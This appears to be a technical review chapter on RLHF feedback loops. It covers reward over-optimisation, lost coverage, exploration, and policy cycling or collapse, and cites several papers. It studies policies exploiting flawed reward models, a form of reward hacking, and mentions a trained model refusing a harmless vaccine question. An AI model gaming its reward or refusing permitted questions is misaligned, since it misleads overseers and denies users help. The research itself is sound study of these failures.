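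Since y is a multiple of w, the update can change the length of w but not its direction. If the initial reward model gives weight only to the first feature, every later one will too, and the policy's answers will always have the form (r, 0).

If the initial answer has a small positive r and the steps are small enough, r grows for as long as the rating is higher than the score, and stops when the two are equal. This happens at r = 3.78, where both are 2.86. The policy has gone well past the best answer of this form, (2, 0), which people would rate 7.4, and it never finds out that the second feature matters. At this equilibrium, the reward model is wrong about what would happen if the answer changed:

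| Change to the answer | Change in score per unit | Change in people's rating per unit |
|---|---|---|
| More of the first feature | +0.76 | −3.06 |
| More of the second feature | 0 | +1.72 |

Suppose the policy accounts for retraining. The retrained reward model would give each new answer its actual rating, so the policy would in effect maximise the rating minus the cost. It would end up near (1.94, 0.97), which people rate 9.98.

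The reward model at the bad equilibrium is performatively stable, since its error on its own data is zero. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be over-optimised. In this example, the reward model scores the policy's answer accurately, but the policy could have given far better answers.

The proof depends heavily on the policy giving only one answer at a time. If the policy sometimes varied its answers, the ratings would show that less of the first feature and more of the second would be better. The proof also uses ratings instead of comparisons, although Gauthier and colleagues also derive the split of the gradient for comparisons. The result therefore shows that a misaligned equilibrium is possible, but experiments are needed to test whether it persists when the policy explores.

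### Adding the missing term back

Computing the steering gradient exactly requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose two versions of an approximation called foresighted policy optimisation (FPO).

The relaxed version adds a correction to each answer's score:

−(score − true rating) × (squared size of the score's gradient)

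The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones, most of all where training would change the score quickly. It requires the true rating, which a developer doesn't have for every new answer. The lookahead version estimates the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably been overrating it, and may still be. When the data are comparisons, both versions of the correction use preference probabilities instead of ratings.

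Their main simulation replaces the linear reward model with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. An answer is a list of ten numbers, and the true rating again has a single peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps and produces five new answers with some random variation, and the reward model trains on the latest 50. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the best answer, then drifted away from it. With the relaxed correction, it converged close to the best answer across five random seeds.

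Gauthier and colleagues then varied standard training to find what causes the collapse. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated it. Storing the latest 500 answers instead of one didn't reliably help, but keeping every answer from the start of training let the policy approach the optimum. So in this simulation, the collapse comes from a reward model that is too simple to fit the true ratings and trains only on recent data. Using a larger model or keeping more past answers can fix it without a steering term.

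The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during a simulated run. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version that inverts the matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean the same direction).

### The test on a language model

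The second experiment trains Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy writes eight short answers. Standard training picks the answer with the highest score, while FPO picks the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then trains on the chosen answer. A frozen copy of the original Llama model, called the oracle, stands in for people. It writes a reference answer and supplies the preference between that answer and the chosen one. The reward model learns from this preference by updating only its last layer.

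Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

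The 63.2% is a large effect, but the relaxed version has an unfair advantage. It uses the oracle's judgments of all eight candidates to choose one, while standard training gets the oracle's judgment only after choosing. A developer who had access to people's real preferences at that point could just pick the answer they like best. The lookahead version is the one developers could use, and its advantage is small, at 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. These p-values cover only the variation between questions. Each method had a single training run, so a different random seed could plausibly change the result.

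This experiment also uses an unusual definition of "preference", in which the oracle prefers whichever answer it assigns a higher probability, word by word. Since the oracle is a copy of the model that the policy started from, correcting towards its preferences may work largely by keeping the policy close to its starting point. That could well preserve truthfulness, but it differs from learning what people want. The published comparisons also leave out the original model, so they don't show whether standard training made the model worse or merely improved it less.

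Some of the relaxed FPO model's wins may reflect caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it declined to give any information, while the standard model correctly answered that none do. All three models scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

Gauthier and colleagues call the language-model experiment a proof of concept and name its small scale and the assumption of strong convexity as the main limits of their work. I would add that training only the last layer gives the reward model little capacity, and their own simulations collapse under that condition. The lookahead correction might therefore matter less when all of the reward model's layers are trained.

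### What repeated retraining repairs

Wolf and colleagues follow common practice more closely by retraining the reward model from scratch and optimising the policy at length in every round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for human judges. Its "gold" scores never change, so any failure comes from the loop and not from shifting or self-reinforcing feedback. The policy has 410 million parameters and the learned reward models have 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answers 1,000 prompts, the gold model labels pairs of its answers, a new reward model is trained on the labels, and the policy trains on the new model's scores for 6,000 steps.

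Repeated retraining reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200), even though the learned reward model still scored the policy highly. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at that distance. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design.

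Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. This agrees with the simulation in which Gauthier and colleagues kept every past answer, and with the example where fitting all the data stopped the estimate from alternating between 0 and 1. Old comparisons limit how far one new policy can move the next reward model, and they preserve evidence about answers the current policy no longer generates.

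When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging models from different rounds did not match pooling the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, combining their scores came close to matching pooling by the fourth round. Larger reward models also did better in general, which again suggests that limited capacity is part of the problem.

Retraining did not reliably repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting the policy from the original model in every round with continuing from the latest policy, and found restarting the most robust choice. Policies that continued had often over-optimised an early reward model, and later, better reward models did not correct this. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while restarted policies that used the same method of sampling comparisons improved every time. Starting each round partway between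 the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady gains on average but could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong.

One likely reason is that long training reduces the variety of a policy's answers. If a policy almost never generates good answers, it has little chance to learn from a reward model that would score them highly.

These results show that the policy's starting point can matter even when the feedback is consistent, as it would if the loop had more than one basin of attraction. Four rounds are too few to tell a stable equilibrium from very slow recovery. Running both kinds of policy for many more rounds would show whether they converge on the same behavior.

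## Can the learner stop seeing the comparisons that would correct it?

A policy trained on a reward model stops producing answers that the reward model gives low scores, so people stop comparing those answers. If a low score was a mistake, it can last even when people label every comparison honestly and the reward model could represent their preferences exactly. This lost coverage is the same problem that economists found in pricing decades ago and call incomplete learning.

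### An answer scored 5 too low

Suppose answers A and B are equally good and the reference model writes them equally often, but the reward model scores A 5 points too low. With β = 1, the policy writes A about 1/148 as often as B (a ratio of e^(−5)). With β = 0.5, it writes A about 1/22,000 as often as B (e^(−10)).

The effect on the data is just as large. If the policy writes both answers in each comparison, and A makes up a share p of what it writes, then only 2p(1 − p) of the comparisons are between A and B. Nearly all the others compare B with itself and teach the learner nothing. The table shows roughly how long a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 takes to bring the estimated gap from −5 back to −1:

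| Source of the comparisons | A–B comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with β = 1 | 1 in 75 | 1,700 |
| Policy with β = 0.5 | 1 in 11,000 | 125,000 |
| Policy with β = 0.25 | 1 in 240 million | 1.5 billion |
| A and B every time | all | 100 |

If A and B are equally good, losing A does little harm beyond reducing variety. But the learner is almost as slow when A is better. With a true gap of 1 and β = 0.5, it still needs about 85,000 comparisons.

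In most trial-and-error learning, the learner corrects an overrated option by trying it and getting poor results. This correction is weaker when both answers in a comparison come from the same policy. If the reward model scores B too high by 5, the policy writes B almost every time, so B is rarely compared with an answer that could beat it. Taking one answer in each pair from the reference model would solve this. Half the comparisons would then be between A and B, and the learner would need about 200 of them.

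A real reward model uses the same parameters to score many answers, so training on answers similar to A also changes A's score. This may correct the error even if no comparison includes A, but it can also make the error worse.

### Resting points that don't attract

At any β above zero, the learner in this example eventually recovers. If the policy instead always writes the answer with the higher score, A and B are never compared, so the average update is zero at every negative gap. If something pushes the estimate from −5 to −4, it stays at −4.

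By contrast, the anchored learner's labels push its estimate back to −1.66, so the developer has to change how people give feedback. With lost coverage, the feedback is fine but none of it covers A, so about 100 ordinary comparisons between A and B are enough to correct the estimate. The usual check on fresh data misses both errors because both estimates are performatively stable.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) shows what can happen when labels stop while the policy is still changing. One person gave about 600 labels to agents learning two simulated tasks. When all the labels came from the first 100 episodes, the agents kept improving on the learned reward but gradually got worse at the real task. In the lunar landing task, the learned reward favoured being near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed.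 In separate runs with the same number of labels spread over more of the training, the agents performed well without this decline.

These labels stopped because of the schedule, not because the policy avoided certain behaviour. Each task also had only one run of each kind. The later runs suggest that continued feedback prevents the error, but because they started afresh, they don't test whether it would have repaired the first agents.

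### The seller who charges the wrong price for ever

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example of incomplete learning simple enough to solve exactly. A seller offers a product to one customer at a time, at a price between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9 × price or 0.8 − 0.3 × price, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is 0.78 if the first formula is right and 1.33 if the second is.

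At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either one. A seller who always charges the price that looks best will choose this price when they assign the second formula a probability of 0.67, and their belief will never change after that.

A seller's belief can end at 0.67 even if it starts elsewhere. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with straight-line demand like this, the belief can never cross that value. If the seller starts at 0.5 and the second formula is true, the belief can't get past 0.67 to reach 1, so it always converges to 0.67. If the first formula is true, it converges to 0.67 half the time. A seller who gets stuck there loses 6% or 8% of the best possible revenue from every later customer, depending on which formula is true.

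Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe the uninformative point in a related model as an attractor. In the preference example, the gap stays wherever the last informative comparison left it, and nothing moves it towards −5 in particular. But the remedy in both cases is to collect data that would expose the error, from a different price or a different pair of answers.

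A seller who never experiments can still learn the truth. In a second example by Harrison and colleagues, with S-shaped demand curves, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 0.54. The uninformative price, 0.95, falls within that jump, so the seller never charges it and learns the truth quickly. The jump removes a wrong resting point here, unlike the jump in the policy in the earlier example with formal and plain answers, which created one.

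### How much experimentation is enough?

Harrison and colleagues tested two small changes to the seller's rule in the straight-line example, measuring losses in units of the ideal revenue from one customer. With the original rule, the seller had lost about 27 units after 500 customers, and the loss kept growing at a constant rate. A seller who kept every price at least 0.2 away from 1 lost only about 7 units over 10,000 customers. A seller who charged 0.5 whenever their belief was within 0.3 of 0.67 lost about 4 units over 2,000 customers.

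Those rules rely on knowing the uninformative price in advance. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, analyse a seller who knows only that demand is a straight line. If the seller always charges the price that looks best, total losses can grow in proportion to the number of periods, T. They prove that no rule can guarantee total losses that grow more slowly than √T, and that a seller can come within a logarithmic factor of this by meeting two conditions:

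- The squared differences between the prices and their average must add up to at least a constant times √t after t periods.
- The squared departures from the price that looks best must add up to no more than a constant times √t.

Experimenting in a fixed share of periods breaks the second condition and costs as much in the long run as never experimenting. The seller can satisfy both conditions by keeping the price in period t at least a constant times 1/t^(1/4) away from the average of past prices. This distance halves each time the number of periods grows sixteenfold. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proposed a shrinking "taboo interval" of this kind and proved that the seller eventually learns the best price.

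Very few experiments can be enough to keep a learner from settling on the wrong values. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2017) simulates a company that pays households to use less electricity. When the company always offered the price that looked best, its offers quickly settled at a value that was wrong on average. When it also offered 8 cents more than the average past price on random days, with probability 0.2/√t on day t, its estimates converged to the truth. These experiments took place on only about 20 days out of 2,500.

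*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist who is the closest match to a policy that stops writing an answer. The florist can bid for advertising clicks, and a bid of zero provides no information about how well bidding works. A florist who assigns only a 2% prior probability to bidding being profitable, and who acts on a point estimate, never bids. In the simulation, this florist gives up more than half of the attainable revenue every season.

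Posterior sampling avoids this trap. The florist draws one possible market at random, according to the current probabilities, and acts as if it were the real one. If the florist draws once per season, the first bid comes after 50 seasons on average, as expected from a 2% chance per draw. If the florist draws again every period, it takes about three seasons. This works only if the florist gives the true market some probability.

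### Does online RLHF need deliberate exploration?

Some theorists have proved that learning from the policy's own answers can take exponentially many samples, while others have proved that it is efficient.

The negative results concern good answers that the starting model almost never writes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites two such proofs, one by Xie and colleagues and one by Foster and colleagues. To see how they work, suppose people prefer A to B by a gap of 1, but the reference model writes A only once in 22,000 answers. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^10, or about 22,000, so it writes A half the time. A learner that starts from the reference model needs about 11,000 comparisons on average before A first appears. If β is 0.05 and the reference model writes A once in 485 million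 answers, the ideal policy still writes A half the time, but the average wait grows to about 240 million comparisons.

Methods such as exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced, try to avoid this wait. Asghari and colleagues say these methods add a bonus that steers the policy towards answers whose rewards are uncertain. According to Kim and colleagues, exploration methods can reduce or remove the dependence on the starting model, but they often require optimising complex and impractical objectives. A learner choosing between two known answers can easily give A a bonus before anyone has seen it, but a learner choosing among all possible essays first has to find the good one, usually by sampling from the policy.

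The positive results are the regret bounds for greedy learners in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF* and in Kang's analysis of greedy alignment methods. Both rely on the KL penalty to keep some probability on every answer, and the constants in such bounds can be exponential in 1/β. In the table above, the learner with β = 0.5 recovers without exploring, as these results suggest, but it needs about 125,000 comparisons.

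Kim and colleagues explain why on-policy data can still work well. They study a version of DPO that repeatedly collects a batch of comparisons from the current policy and refits to that batch. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the ideal one, so it generates more of the answers needed to tell good policies apart, and the next batch is more informative. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

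To make "more informative" precise, they describe each answer by a list of features and measure how much those features vary in each direction across a policy's answers. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the ideal policy's answers vary at most C times as much as the current policy's. If C is 1, the current policy's answers vary at least as much as the ideal policy's in every direction. If C is 10,000, there is some direction in which they vary only 1/10,000 as much.

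Here, C is the worst coefficient among policies within a given distance of the ideal one. Ignoring constants, a learner that updates its policy needs about C × ln(1/ε) comparisons to reach an error of ε, provided each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to C. A learner that only samples from the starting model needs about C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the first learner needs about 30,000 comparisons and the second about 4 million. The logarithmic count can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because noisy labels leave an error of around 1/√N after N comparisons, even with perfect coverage.

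So updating the policy can save most of the later comparisons, but the learner still has to get through the first batch. C can be as large as e^(2r), where r is the distance between the starting policy and the ideal one, though it may be much smaller. Kim and colleagues also assume that:

- the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly;
- the learner can represent the ideal policy;
- the features stay fixed;
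- the ideal policy's own answers vary in every direction.

The negative and positive results are therefore compatible. Greedy sampling is a reasonable choice if the reference model already writes good answers fairly often, the penalty is strong and the reference stays fixed, but a poor one if good answers are rare at the start or β is small. Replacing the reference model also weakens the protection. In the example with β = 1, making the trained policy the new reference and training again on the same scores lowers A's frequency relative to B from 1/148 to 1/22,000, the same drop that halving β would cause.

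Kim and colleagues also propose choosing some of the answers in advance so that they cover every feature direction. In their theory, this removes the dependence on C, and the learner converges in two rounds. Like the seller who avoids the uninformative price, the developer has to know beforehand which data would be informative. In the paper's language-model experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

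### Exploration at scale

Asghari and colleagues tested deliberate exploration on a policy with nine billion parameters. They added 100 small networks to the reward model, each producing its own scores. This increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 responses. The algorithm then selects for comparison the two responses for which the 100 networks' predictions of the winner differ most.

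One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing two responses at random would often waste a label on a pair like the first.

Exploration brought the largest improvement over offline training. Asghari and colleagues project that training with exploration on a million labels would match offline training on a billion. They estimated this thousandfold gain by extending fitted curves far beyond their data, since the experiments had only 200,000 training prompts.

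Before they could measure any of this, they had to stop their online runs from suddenly deteriorating, as earlier ones had. Returning to a version saved before the drop limited the damage, and lowering the learning rate delayed the drop, but both gave worse results than the fix they settled on, which they call an "affirmative nudge".

The policy's training signal for a response is normally the predicted probability that it wins the comparison, minus one half. A response with a 60% chance of winning gets +0.1, and its opponent gets −0.1. Adding a nudge of 0.02 to both signals would change them to +0.12 and −0.08, so training would push the likely winner up slightly more than it pushes its opponent down.

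Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't establish what caused the deterioration. One possibility is that lowering a response's probability shifts probability to other text, including text nobody has compared, and the nudge reduces this shift. Lost coverage alone is an unlikely cause, because a learner that never sees a good answer again should stop improving, not get sharply worse.

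The exploration method can also restore only some of the lost coverage, because it chooses only among responses that the current policy writes. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the chance that A and B both appear is about 10% with 16 responses, up from 1.3% with two. With β = 0.5, the chance is only about 1 in 1,400 even with 16 responses. The experiment also chose each next word or word fragment from the model's five most likely options, so an answer that needs an option outside those five at any point can never appear, however many responses the policy writes.

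A developer can avoid this limit by asking people to compare the policy's answers with answers from the reference model, an older version of the policy or a different model. If the reward model predicts these choices much less accurately than choices between the policy's own answers, lost coverage is a likely explanation. The new labels then also provide the data needed to correct it.

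## When does preference learning cycle or collapse?

Even when labels are honest and people still compare every answer, a policy may cycle among several answers forever, or it may put nearly all its probability on one, leaving far less variety than anyone intended.

A reward model trained on a fixed mix of comparisons can't cycle if its steps are small. Its mean field is the negative gradient of the loss, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient. A cycle would have to return to its starting loss, which is impossible if the loss falls all the way round. This also holds for neural networks and misspecified models.

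The argument fails if the policy generates the responses being compared, because the loss then changes as the policy does. It also fails if the developer keeps replacing the reference model. On-policy data alone is harmless if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so cycling usually involves preferences that can't be fit by giving each response a score.

The simplest cyclic preferences work like rock-paper-scissors. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 1/2 + a. Pooling raters can produce this pattern. If equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, and the other two pairs split the same way. Two-thirds is the most that pooling can produce, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. A stronger cycle requires individuals to be inconsistent, perhaps because they judge different pairs by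 different qualities.

### The iterated IPO map

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues analyse what happens when a developer repeats IPO, which maximises the policy's win rate minus the usual penalty. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, each round has an exact solution:

new probability of i ∝ (current probability of i)^α × (base probability of i)^(1−α) × e^(β × win rate of i)

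The win rate of i is the average probability that people prefer i to an answer from the sampling mix. Three settings control the loop:

- λ is the on-policy share, the fraction of the sampling mix that comes from the current policy. The rest comes from a fixed source.
- α is the reference refresh. At α = 0 the reference model never changes, and at α = 1 each round's reference is the latest policy.
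- β is the update strength. It is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient that β stood for in earlier sections, so β = 4 here means a penalty of 0.25.

Suppose the base reference and the fixed source both write A, B and C equally often. By symmetry, the equal mix is an equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors preferences. To test its stability, let d_A, d_B and d_C be small deviations of the three probabilities from one third, which add up to zero. A beats B and loses to C, so its win rate becomes 1/2 + λa(d_B − d_C). Near one third, a small change in an answer's log-probability changes its probability by a third as much. The map is therefore approximately

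new d_A = α × d_A + (aβλ/3) × (d_B − d_C)

and likewise for B and C. The first part shrinks the deviation without turning it. The second part is at right angles to the deviation, because the list (d_B − d_C, d_C − d_A, d_A − d_B) is perpendicular to (d_A, d_B, d_C). That list is also √3 times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared size of the deviation by

α² + a²β²λ²/3

If this is more than 1, the equal mix is unstable and the policy spirals away from it. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if α + (βλ/2) × S is less than 1, where S measures the strength of the preferences and equals √3 × a here. Under that condition, each round brings any two policies closer together.

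For a = 0.3, where people prefer each winner 80% of the time, the thresholds are:

| Reference refresh α | On-policy share λ | Convergence guaranteed for β below | Equal mix unstable for β above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | never | 0 |

Halving λ doubles both thresholds, because λ and β enter only as a product. Between the thresholds, the policy returns to the equal mix after a small deviation, but no theorem covers large deviations. For example, with α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 4, small deviations shrink by 15% a round. A policy that starts with 91% of its probability on A also spirals in to the equal mix, but this doesn't show that policies with other starting points would.

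At β = 6, a policy that starts at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C swings more and more widely for about 20 rounds. After that, each answer's share rises and falls between roughly 9% and 66% about every six rounds.

For DPO, Chen and colleagues derive the same condition with 16a²β²λ²/3 in place of a²β²λ²/3, so the threshold for β is a quarter as high, or 1.25 with α = 0.5 and λ = 1. This is because IPO adds up probabilities while DPO adds up log-odds, and near an even split, a change of one percentage point in probability changes the log-odds by 0.04. Their convergence guarantee for DPO is very conservative. In this example with λ = 0.5, it covers only values of β below about 0.007, while instability starts at 2.5.

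### Overshooting and lag

When α is below 1, the oscillation in this map comes from overshooting. Each round, the policy moves all the way to the best response to answers that an older policy wrote. If it moved only halfway there in log-probabilities, with β = 6 and α = 0.5, deviations from the equal mix would shrink by 9% a round instead of growing by 15%.

With very small steps, the equal mix is stable for every β. The cyclic preferences push the policy around the equal mix, and the fixed part of the reference pulls it towards that mix. Updating after every small batch should therefore be less prone to this kind of oscillation than refitting completely each round.

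Small steps don't help if a separate reward model and the policy lag behind each other. Let r_A be A's score and x_A the deviation of A's log-probability from its value in the equal mix. If the policy writes both answers in each comparison, the mean field near the equal mix has the form

rate of r_A = k × [(4a/3)(x_B − x_C) − r_A]

rate of x_A = m × [r_A / penalty − x_A]

with matching equations for B and C. The constants k and m are the speeds of the reward model and the policy. Looking for solutions that rotate at constant size gives the boundary of stability. The equal mix is unstable when

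4a / (√3 × penalty) > √q + 1/√q

where q is the ratio of the two speeds. The right side is smallest, at 2, when the speeds are equal. With a = 0.3 and a penalty of 0.25, the left side is 2.77, so the mix is unstable unless one component is more than about 5.5 times as fast as the other. The equal mix is this system's only equilibrium, so a learner that leaves it has nowhere else to settle. The usual result is a limit cycle, and smaller steps don't remove it, because the mean field itself circulates.

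The strongest cycle that consistent raters can produce has a = 1/6. At the same penalty, the left side is only 1.54, so the mix is stable at any ratio of speeds.

### Loops, spirals and limit cycles

With α = 1 and λ = 1, the reference no longer pulls on the policy. For very small β, the map follows a differential equation in which each answer's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its win rate minus one half. The three win rates always add up to 3/2, so the rates of change add up to zero and the product of the three probabilities stays constant. The policy goes round a closed loop that depends on where it starts. If it starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, each share varies between 19% and 50%.

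These loops are not limit cycles, because they don't attract nearby paths. If noise pushes the policy onto a neighbouring loop, the policy stays there until noise pushes it again.

With any fixed β above zero, the same learner spirals outwards, because each round's finite step slightly reduces the product of the probabilities. At β = 0.5 and a = 0.3, a small deviation takes about 185 rounds to double, and at β = 4 it grows by 22% a round. Eventually the policy cycles between writing almost only B, then almost only A, then almost only C.

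Each new policy in this sequence beats the one before it. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor would see steady progress even though the policy is cycling. Comparing the latest version with much older ones would reveal the cycle.

Benaïm gives a general result for noisy updates with two free parameters, such as the probabilities of three answers, which must add up to 1. The result assumes that the estimate stays bounded, the steps shrink suitably and the equilibria are isolated. Any point that the estimate keeps coming back to must then be one of the following:

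- an equilibrium;
- a point on a closed loop of the differential equation;
- a point on a closed chain of equilibria and the paths that join them.

The neutral loops are an example of the second case. The third applies to the edge of the triangle of possible policies, where always writing B, always writing A and always writing C are equilibria joined by paths. If β shrinks over time, which case applies depends on the second Robbins–Monro condition, that the squared values of β have a finite sum. If this holds, the total outward drift is finite and the policy keeps circling on one loop inside the triangle; otherwise, it drifts out to the edge.

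(An earlier example also circled for ever, but there the noise from slowly shrinking steps kept pushing the estimate past one-sided equilibria.)

The theorem rules out chaos in two dimensions, where paths of a differential equation can't cross. It doesn't apply to real reward models, which have far more parameters, or to maps with large steps.

### Collapse onto one answer

When people's preferences are consistent, the policy can lose almost all its variety. Chen and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences, where answers can be ranked so that each one beats a lower-ranked answer at least as often as it beats any answer ranked between the two. Bradley–Terry preferences are a special case.

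In the running example, where people prefer A three times in four, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.25 whatever the sampling mix. If the base reference writes both equally often, the iterated IPO map becomes

new log-odds of A = α × old log-odds + 0.25β

It settles at 0.25β/(1 − α). With β = 4, this gives:

| Reference refresh α | Final share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 99.995% |
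| 1 | approaches 100% |

Refreshing the reference therefore has the same long-run effect as multiplying the penalty by 1 − α. A developer who sets a penalty of 0.25 and uses α = 0.9 ends up with the policy that a penalty of 0.025 would produce. With DPO, α = 0.5 squares the final odds of A over B, raising them from 81 to 6,561.

At α = 1, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the preferred response, however slight the preference. If people prefer A to B 51% of the time, the log-odds of A over B rise by 0.04 a round at β = 4, and after 250 rounds the policy writes A about 22,000 times as often as B. Chen and colleagues prove that in this regime the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, falls to zero. For α below 1, the entropy stays above zero, though it can be tiny.

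On-policy sampling does not seem to drive the collapse, although the term βλ/(1 − α) in their bound on the concentration might suggest that it does. The parameter λ only changes the opponents that determine the win rates, and it has no effect in the two-answer example. In their simulations, more on-policy sampling left the final policies slightly more varied.

Collapse is harmful even if the remaining answer is the one most people prefer. In the 51% case, nearly half of people prefer the answer that the policy has stopped writing. Many tasks, such as suggesting names or writing stories, also need different answers on different occasions. A collapsed policy also stops generating the comparisons that could correct a mistake.

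Iteration can also correct a ranking. In the earlier example, people preferred A to B and to C 60% of the time, but B to C 90% of the time, and a single round of IPO with equal sampling ranks B first. If the policy supplies all the comparisons and the reference is fully refreshed, the policy stops producing C, because C does worse than A against every opponent. It then shifts from B to A, because people prefer A to B. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one answer beats every other, some sampling mix makes IPO rank it first, but no single mix does this for every set of preferences.

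### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues ran the map on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in ratings for that quality into a choice probability.

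This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They left out the rest and ran each of these for 3,000 rounds. Among the cyclic cases, raising α or βλ increased the average size of the oscillations, though cases differed widely. Among the transitive cases, raising either one drove the average entropy towards zero. DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on the size of its oscillations.

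They also tested two example cases with preferences estimated from five simulated comparisons per pair, and the same broad patterns appeared. They drew each estimate once and held it fixed for the whole run, so this tests the effect of errors in the preferences but not of fresh noise in each round.

The results support the claim that the instability isn't limited to perfect rock-paper-scissors. They are weak evidence about how often language models cycle, because the experiments iterate a formula instead of training a model. The cycles come from switching qualities at random between pairs, so the 1.6% of prompts with cycles doesn't estimate how often real raters produce them. The formula also gives every response its own probability, whereas a language model's responses share parameters.

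### Aiming for a mixture

If no answer beats all the others, a developer can aim for a mixture of answers instead of a ranking. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a target called the minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. It is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred answer. When three answers beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, the minimax winner writes each one equally often. When one answer beats every other, it always writes that answer, so it doesn't protect minority preferences. For example, if A and B are the only answers and 60% of people prefer A, it never writes B.

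Because the game is symmetric, one policy can learn to play it by playing against itself. Swamy and colleagues do this with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which samples several behaviours from the policy and rewards each according to how often people prefer it to the others. They prove that with a no-regret learning algorithm, the average of the past policies approaches the minimax winner.

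The proof uses the fact that a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time. If the policy has no regret, no fixed answer would have won much more than half the time against the sequence of past policies. So no answer can win much more than half its comparisons with the average of those policies.

The iterated IPO map with α = 1 and λ = 1 is one of these self-play algorithms. With three answers, β = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the standard regret bound implies that no answer wins more than 52.4% of its comparisons with the average policy. Under rock-paper-scissors preferences, the latest policy spirals away from the equal mix, but the average policy improves because deviations on opposite sides of the loop cancel out.

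Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks. When they combined preferences from several sub-populations to form a cycle, SPO consistently found the mixture, while learning through a reward model always ended at a policy with no variety.

The average policy is awkward to use for language models because it requires storing and running every past model, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the latest policy doesn't converge with a large class of standard methods.

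One remedy is a penalty towards a fixed reference. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the objective, which the first policy tries to raise and the second to lower:

(probability that the first policy's answer wins) − τ × (first policy's KL divergence from the reference) + τ × (second policy's KL divergence from the reference)

The penalty pulls both policies towards the reference policy, which damps the rotation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the latest policy converges in this penalised game. But the penalty also moves the equilibrium. In the running example, with τ = 0.25 and an even reference, the equilibrium policy writes A 73% of the time, whereas the minimax winner always writes A.

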